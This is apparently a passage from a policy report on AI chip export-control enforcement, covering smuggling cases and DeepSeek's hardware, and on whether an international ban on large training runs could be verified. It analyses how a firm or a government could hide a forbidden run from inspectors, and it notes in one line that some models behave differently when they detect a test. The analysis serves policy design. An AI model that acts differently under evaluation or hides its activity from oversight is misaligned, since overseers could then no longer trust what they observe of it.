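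In July 2025, Bloomberg examined Chinese investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for about three dozen data centres in the western deserts, with a total of more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The plans do not prove that the chips were delivered. A developer may name Nvidia chips to impress the official who allocates land, and Bloomberg could not establish how the companies would get them. Former American officials told Bloomberg they believed there were only about 25,000 restricted chips in China. The officials had access to intelligence, but they also had reason to think well of controls they had run.

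None of these methods is as good as the air samples that exposed CFC-11 emissions, because a chip running in Xinjiang leaves no trace that a foreign station can detect. Satellite images show power stations and substations, which indicate the size of a data centre but not whose chips are inside.

### Real labels on dummy servers

Court cases show in more detail how smugglers operate. On 19 March 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The Department of Justice announced in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that Liaw and Sun had been arrested and Chang was a fugitive. Prosecutors charged each with conspiring to break export law, smuggle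 goods and defraud the United States, according to CFO Dive.

The indictment alleges that the men sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that placed orders on behalf of buyers in China. To satisfy inspectors, the men allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy machines. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb China's access* (2026) describes how, in one case, people used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reproduces stills from footage that prosecutors cite as evidence. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said the alleged conduct broke its policies. It suspended the two employees and ended its relationship with Sun.

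The claims in the Super Micro case, including that fake machines were given real labels, are allegations. By contrast, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export. Prosecutors said that people in that scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

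Both forms of disguised compliance fool an inspector who checks only labels, but electricity use could expose the dummies. A working server with eight of these chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a site that claims to be running 1,000 of them should be using about 1.25 megawatts at that rate. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the two.

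The size of the alleged scheme is also a check on the national estimates. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000, $2.5 billion buys about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. If all of them reached China over two years, this one group would have supplied about 33,000 a year, nearly a quarter of the median estimate for 2024, and the estimate of 25,000 chips in the whole country would look much too low.

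### Megaspeed and the slow blacklist

BIS can put a company on its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell the company American goods, which BIS usually refuses. Listing can be slow, as shown by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese games business.

Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to a government statement summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not add the company to the Entity List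 until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls.

The listing came about two weeks after news outlets reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the spying accusation groundless. The publicity probably forced the decision, since the investigation was already two years old.

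A shortage of staff could explain some of the delay. In 2025 BIS had a budget of about $191 million and between 500 and 600 employees for all its work, which covers far more than chips. Grunewald and Fist reported that a single export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia. The sales in the Super Micro case alone were worth 13 times the agency's yearly budget. Congress raised that budget to about $235 million for 2026.

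But the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Overwork would explain fewer additions, but probably not 13 months without any. The administration had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory chipmaker CXMT. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, President Trump replied that Lutnick had been trying to avoid damaging relations with China.

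That is forbearance, but these officials were protecting a diplomatic relationship, whereas the mayors in Lima were protecting their votes. Megaspeed is a less certain example of forbearance than the wider pause, because criminal investigators sometimes prefer not to alert a suspect. Democratic lawmakers are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's inquiry.

The listing may also add little. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that BIS left out a designation it needs to cover chips made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced ones.

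### What DeepSeek used

DeepSeek's model V3, released in December 2024, was nearly as good as leading American models, which made people wonder whether the controls worked at all. According to its technical paper, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with the 2022 export limits, and the United States banned its export there in 2023. If DeepSeek bought the chips before the ban, it broke no rule. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek acquired them lawfully.

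American officials investigated whether DeepSeek had also obtained banned chips. Singapore charged three men with fraud after the inquiry drew attention to the city, according to WorldECR (2025). The charges concern lies told to a supplier, so even a conviction would not show that DeepSeek received banned chips.

A more serious claim followed in February 2026, when a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to sell to China. The official did not explain how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. An anonymous official in a government arguing over export policy is a weak source for such a specific claim. Someone with purchase records, or who had worked at the data centre, could verify or refute it.

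Nvidia has also been too quick to dismiss such reports. In December 2025 The Information described smugglers who equipped data centres abroad, let inspectors see them and then took them apart for shipment to China. Nvidia called this far-fetched and said it had seen no evidence of it. Three months later, the Super Micro indictment alleged a similar deception.

V3 is also useful for judging the new limit on rentals. Training it took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company that rented 750 chips of similar power, just under the limit, could do the same work in

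2,800,000 / 750 ≈ 3,700 hours

or about five months. The limit would therefore slow a Chinese developer without preventing it from training a model like V3 abroad. It would be a much greater obstacle to the largest models of 2026, which need far more computing.

### What a leaking ban can still do

Critics often point to smuggling as proof that the controls have failed. Supporters of the controls reply that a ban can make chips scarcer and more expensive even if some are smuggled, just as India's ban on prenatal sex tests seems to have raised the price of an illegal scan.

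Prices on the Chinese black market give this argument some support. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts and company filings to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Servers with eight Blackwell chips sold for around 50 per cent more than in the United States. At that premium, a buyer with a fixed budget gets a third fewer chips, usually without Nvidia's technical support. But some of the premium may reflect a worldwide shortage, and Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia did not have to pay it.

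The licensing data are better evidence about volume. Once the United States allowed H200 sales, it approved almost 900,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, while smugglers brought in perhaps 140,000 chips in all of 2024. Companies may have asked for more than they meant to buy, and demand for AI chips grew a lot between the two periods. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that smuggling replaced only part of the trade the ban had stopped.

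Whether the export bans have held back Chinese AI is a separate question. Chinese firms have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, and some American officials supported selling H200s to China because they hoped this would slow that effort. Beijing evidently expected the same effect and kept the H200s out.

### Sellers as inspectors

BIS cannot visit every data centre in Southeast Asia, so it relies on the companies that sell the chips to check their customers. According to Crowell & Moring, it has published warning signs, such as a buyer who gives no installation address or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips. But a seller who looks closely at a customer may lose the sale. Duflo and her colleagues found the same conflict of interest in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors.

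Bessent has asked whether Nvidia knew its client and made a real effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia points out that it cut off Megaspeed in June 2025, well before the government blacklisted it, and has since set up a board committee on export controls. That is a reasonable defence for the later period, but it doesn't explain the earlier sales, and Nvidia acted only after the Commerce Department had asked for its records. Huang long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling and once remarked that a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly 1.8 tonnes, would not fit in a backpack, but freight companies routinely move heavier goods.

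A seller's ignorance used to be a good defence, because many of the rules apply only to someone who knows, or has reason to know, where the chips are going. Under the November rule, a seller must find out what checks the operator of a foreign data centre makes on its customers and whether Chinese companies own or control any of those customers. If the operator cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Not asking is therefore riskier than before, though a seller can still accept convincing false papers.

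The rule also tries to influence foreign governments. When BIS reviews licences for the five countries, it will consider how well each enforces its own export controls, and the United States may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion (Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*). Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025 (Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*). Until then, a Malaysian official who stopped a shipment to China would mostly have been enforcing American law to the detriment of local business.

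American courts can imprison a middleman who travels to California, but they cannot reach buyers in China, who can replace a lost shipment by ordering through somebody else. The controls therefore depend on deterring sellers and middlemen, who have more to lose. BIS can fine them up to twice the value of a transaction. For a middleman who makes 30 per cent on each deal, the maximum fine would make smuggling unprofitable if the chance of paying it were above 15 per cent. The risk of prison would lower that threshold.

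Data centres that were already giving Chinese companies more computing power than the limit allows have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Their applications should give BIS its first proper count of the rental trade, although it will leave out operators who don't apply.

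## Assessing a ban on large AI training runs

No country appears to prohibit a training run because of its size. Some laws use the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents, but it may still train the model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an "initial filter" for models that may pose a high risk.

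Without a formal ban, there is no enforcement gap to measure. An assessor can only work out what breaking a proposed ban would require and compare the likely violators with people who have broken other bans.

### The draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a ban modelled partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The fullest proposal since then is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks. They want governments to stop anyone from building it until it is safe, which might take decades, and they accept that the political will for this does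 not yet exist.

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first two members of its executive council. The rules for a training run would depend on its size.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
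| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, to train an existing model further | Prohibited |

The last rule exists because developers have already published the parameters of many large models, and nobody can withdraw them. The main limit is lower than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because developers get more out of the same compute every year.

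The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, about 10¹⁵ operations a second.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so small unmonitored clusters would be of little use for a forbidden run. Governments would have 120 days to find and register their existing clusters. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and countries outside the agreement could not normally buy any.

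Finally, governments would restrict research that makes training much more efficient, improves AI chips or helps developers avoid the monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

The draft's exemptions may be a weak point. The coalition's technical body could authorise runs above the limit for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. There are good reasons to allow this, but an AI developer could call a general-purpose model a medical one, just as Chinese developers got around the golf course ban by calling their courses sports centres. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, which is a better safeguard than the county approval used for golf courses, unless both countries want exemptions for their own companies.

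### What a forbidden run would need

Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40 per cent of an H100's full speed is a realistic average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The violator would need

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,800,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 10 kilowatts per eight chips, the servers would need 40 megawatts, and cooling would bring the total to about 45. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes, using the 2025 price of H100s.

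| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Cost of the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $10 billion |

These figures are only a guide. A violator willing to wait nine months would need a third as many chips, and newer chips are faster than the H100.

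The table also shows how much the proposals differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set an absolute limit on training, one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A "ban on large training runs" could therefore apply to a company with $10 million worth of chips, or only to one with $10 billion worth.

A 45-megawatt site is hard to overlook. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, because these need cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from one test in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container.

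Inspectors who find a data centre must also work out whether anyone is using it for a forbidden training run. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and to a power company, cryptocurrency mines look similar to data centres. Inspectors can use satellite images to list sites to visit, but the images can't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors may also miss sites that people deliberately hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the site in the example.

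Better algorithms would make a violation easier to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. At that rate it falls tenfold in about two years, so a violator could move up one row of the table every two years and still get an equally capable model. Training that takes 45 megawatts today would take 4.5 in two years, and satellites would probably miss the site. Progress can also come suddenly, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is thought to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that spreading training over many sites will also make any limit harder to maintain.

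Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a limit low enough to be safe and one high enough that compliance can be checked. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. Similarly, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce than one of 10²⁴, but it would allow much of the training that Scher and colleagues fear.

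### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chips | The chips log traces of their own activity | Owners may be able to tamper with them, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Both sides have to trust the devices |
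| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors repeat some of the declared work and check that the total matches the power used | It needs separate computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

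Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. However, they expect violators to be able to get round the three technical layers until much more research has been done. Their report is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly think that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips at once, but that most of the technical methods need years of work.

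For the years in between, the draft agreement requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. That would work, but it would cost owners so much that governments would come under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

Six layers provide less assurance than their number suggests. Suppose each has a 30 per cent chance of catching a violator, independently of the others. Together they would catch 88 per cent of violators (1 − 0.7⁶). But the three technical layers work only on chips that inspectors already know about, so at a hidden site only the other three remain and the chance falls to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). Those three are not fully independent, because a government that frightens its scientists makes them less likely to report a violation or to be honest in an interview.

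*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with the research limits, many of which would also help to enforce limits on training. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, and five concern declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. How useful each mechanism would be depends a lot on who is breaking the ban.

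### A firm that defies its government

An AI developer could use disguised compliance to break the ban. The draft lets companies keep running their existing models for customers, so a firm could declare that its chips were doing this while some of them trained a new model. The cryptocurrency mine in Fuzhou passed as a computing centre in much the same way.

The firms that can do large AI training runs are bigger than earlier violators of bans and would find it harder to keep a violation secret. The makers of illegal CFC-11 were small, obscure firms. The firms that can afford 32,000 chips are well known, and many people work on each model. Scher and colleagues counted 470 contributors listed in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5. The AI firms also have a large lawful business to lose.

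A chemist can test foam for CFC-11, but nobody can identify a training run by looking at a data centre. Inspectors would have to audit the firm's use of its chips, in what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting":

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours that inspectors have verified

The firm passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. A firm with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors could rule out such a run by verifying 90 per cent of those hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only 0.7 million chip-hours, or 0.3 per cent of the total. To rule that out, inspectors would have to verify about 99.7 per cent of the total, which is probably far more than they could manage with methods nobody has tried at this scale.

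Another approach is to prevent training physically. With current methods, chips must exchange far more data to train a model than to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could make the firm use slow connections between groups of chips, so that it could serve customers but not train efficiently.

Full-time inspectors would help with both. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. The trial in Gujarat suggests that the firm being inspected should neither choose nor pay its inspectors.

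Employees might be even more useful. Scher points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. On those terms, an AI engineer whose report led to a $1 billion fine would receive at least $100 million. It would be difficult to keep several hundred people quiet with that much on offer.

Outsiders could also test the firm's products and look for an improvement that the firm can't explain. This is weaker evidence, since experts can't reliably predict how capable a model should be, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Testing also fails if the firm keeps the new model to itself.

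### A local government that shelters a firm

Chinese counties sheltered golf courses for the income, and Xiao Yi had Fuzhou's departments falsify electricity figures to hide a cryptocurrency mine. A city could similarly protect an AI developer by approving its site as an ordinary cloud business, warning the managers before an inspection, and reporting that everything was in order. The city's superiors might go along with this if exposing the violation would make them look bad too, as Zhou Xueguang found superiors did in other kinds of inspection in China.

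But a city would gain much less from forbidden training than a county gained from a golf course, which raised the price of the land around it. A firm that uses its data centre only to run existing models still pays rent, taxes and an electricity bill, so the city could enforce the ban and keep most of its income. The city would have more reason to tolerate training if the firm threatened to move to a more tolerant city, or if the mayor wanted the fame of having a leading AI company.

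A city also can't make AI chips. A developer could build a golf course with local land and ordinary machinery, but AI chips come from a few factories, mostly in other countries. If a national authority tracks every chip to a particular building, a mayor who lies about what a building does still can't explain why it holds 32,000 chips that are supposed to be elsewhere. The tracking is essential. Nobody was tracking sales of mining machines when the firm in Fuzhou collected its own.

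In a federal country, a state might refuse to help enforce the ban, as New York did when it repealed its own Prohibition law. That would matter less for large training runs than it did for alcohol, because federal agents could easily watch a few hundred data centres, whereas they could not police every bar in the country.

The checks that suit this violator bypass local officials. Inspectors can get electricity figures from the regional grid, and sensors can send their readings straight to a national or international office. Someone then has to stop local staff from tampering with the sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does this at nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Scher suggests international search warrants, partly to avoid lax self-policing. A judge accepted by the host country could approve them, and inspectors would arrive at short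 notice so that local contacts had little time to warn anyone.

### A national government with a secret project

The hardest case is a government that signs the agreement and then breaks it, as the Soviet Union did with whaling and biological weapons. That government's inspectors would report to the people who ordered the violation.

A secret AI project would be harder to set up than the Soviet ones in one respect. A country can grow anthrax in its own laboratories, but very few could make advanced AI chips. The industry depends on TSMC for most of its processors, on three companies for fast memory, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is a partial exception because it has begun to produce some notable chips of its own.

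However, a government could use chips that already exist. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for. The example needs only about 30,000 chips, which is 3 per cent of that million and less than a quarter of the number thought to have been smuggled into China in 2024. Hidden chips would lose much of their value over time, because AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. If inspectors controlled all new production, the risk from hidden chips would shrink, unless better algorithms made up for the chips' age.

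In other respects an AI project would be easier to hide. Soviet whaling left foreign whaling stations without whales, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed people, whereas the traces of a training run are heat and electricity use. An AI project also needs fewer people. Biopreparat employed over 30,000, while DeepSeek's paper on V3 lists 199 authors, though many more people must have built and run the data centre. AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. Scher writes that most of this research takes both human experts and compute until then, but will take only compute afterwards. In both Soviet cases the decisive evidence came from insiders, and a project run mostly by AI would have very few insiders.

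Scher still expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best way of finding covert projects. The draft would require governments to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would remove one of the reasons so few Soviet scientists defected. Inspectors would also interview AI researchers and track where they work, which is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

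Once someone suspects a violation, inspectors need to get into the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but governments are probably also reluctant to make an accusation that could be wrong, or that would lead to a demand to inspect one of their own sites.

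The draft agreement includes a weaker version of the idea. An inspection would need the consent of the whole executive council, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, much as the Soviet Union could block complaints about its biological weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A veto would also be weak evidence of a violation, since a government that was complying might still want to protect military secrets.

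If the council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and foreign officials could meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Nobody could remove 32,000 chips in a day without being seen, although the staff could delete the model. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, so the inspectors would need good information about which ones to inspect.

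### Research on a few chips

Stopping the research that makes training more efficient would be harder than stopping the training itself. A 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which Scher cites, found that researchers had developed around half of the algorithmic advances behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Under the draft, a laboratory could own 16 without telling anyone. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

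The research limits would still have some use, because the other half of the advances took more chips. Engineers also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, and some of the most important advances bring most of their benefit only at a large scale. A researcher with eight chips might have a good idea and be unable to tell whether it works.

The limits would also depend on people obeying the law without being watched. Scher guesses that if governments made this research illegal, total effort on it would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, because researchers would fear prison and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

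The result depends heavily on that guess. If progress continued at its present rate, the site in the example would shrink from 45 megawatts to 10 in about 16 months. If effort fell to 10 per cent of its present level and progress slowed in proportion, this would take nearly 14 years. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much. It might slow less, because the people who carried on might be the most determined and talented, or might have AI systems doing the work.

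### How far governments would want to enforce it

One reason to doubt that a ban would work is that breaking it could be very profitable. If a firm expects to earn $20 billion from a forbidden model and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being punished, only a penalty above $40 billion would deter it. Few firms could pay that, so governments would also have to threaten managers with prison.

The main penalty for the United States or China would be that the other started training again, since nobody can fine or imprison either country. That deters a government only if it would rather have both countries stop than have both continue. It might not deter one that expected to be well ahead by the time its rival found out. The race is close enough to make secret training tempting. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up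 in about six months. Even a government with no secret project of its own might tolerate violations by a favoured company for national prestige.

The first of three reasons for optimism is that so few companies supply the chips. It also helped to get rid of leaded petrol that few companies made the additive. But the last of them bribed officials so it could keep selling it, and chipmakers have far more money at stake. The draft tries to reduce their resistance by letting them keep making chips for permitted uses.

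The second is the cost. Only large companies and governments can afford a run that takes $1 billion worth of chips, so there are few potential violators to watch. By contrast, almost any foam maker could obtain CFC-11.

The third is fear of the technology itself, which had no equivalent among golf developers. A government that believed superintelligence could destroy its own country would have a reason to obey the ban even if nobody was checking, and its scientists would have a reason to report it if it didn't. But many people don't believe this. In a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences, only 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Fear can also lead a government to break the ban. If it is convinced that a rival is secretly building a superintelligence,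 it may decide to build one first, and Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could face this choice.

A ban at around 10²⁶ FLOP looks enforceable today against companies and most governments, because they can't get the chips without someone noticing. It looks much less reliable against the United States or China, either of which could hide a large enough site and block inspections of it. The cost of cheating would also fall about tenfold every two years if research continued, while the temptation would stay the same or grow.
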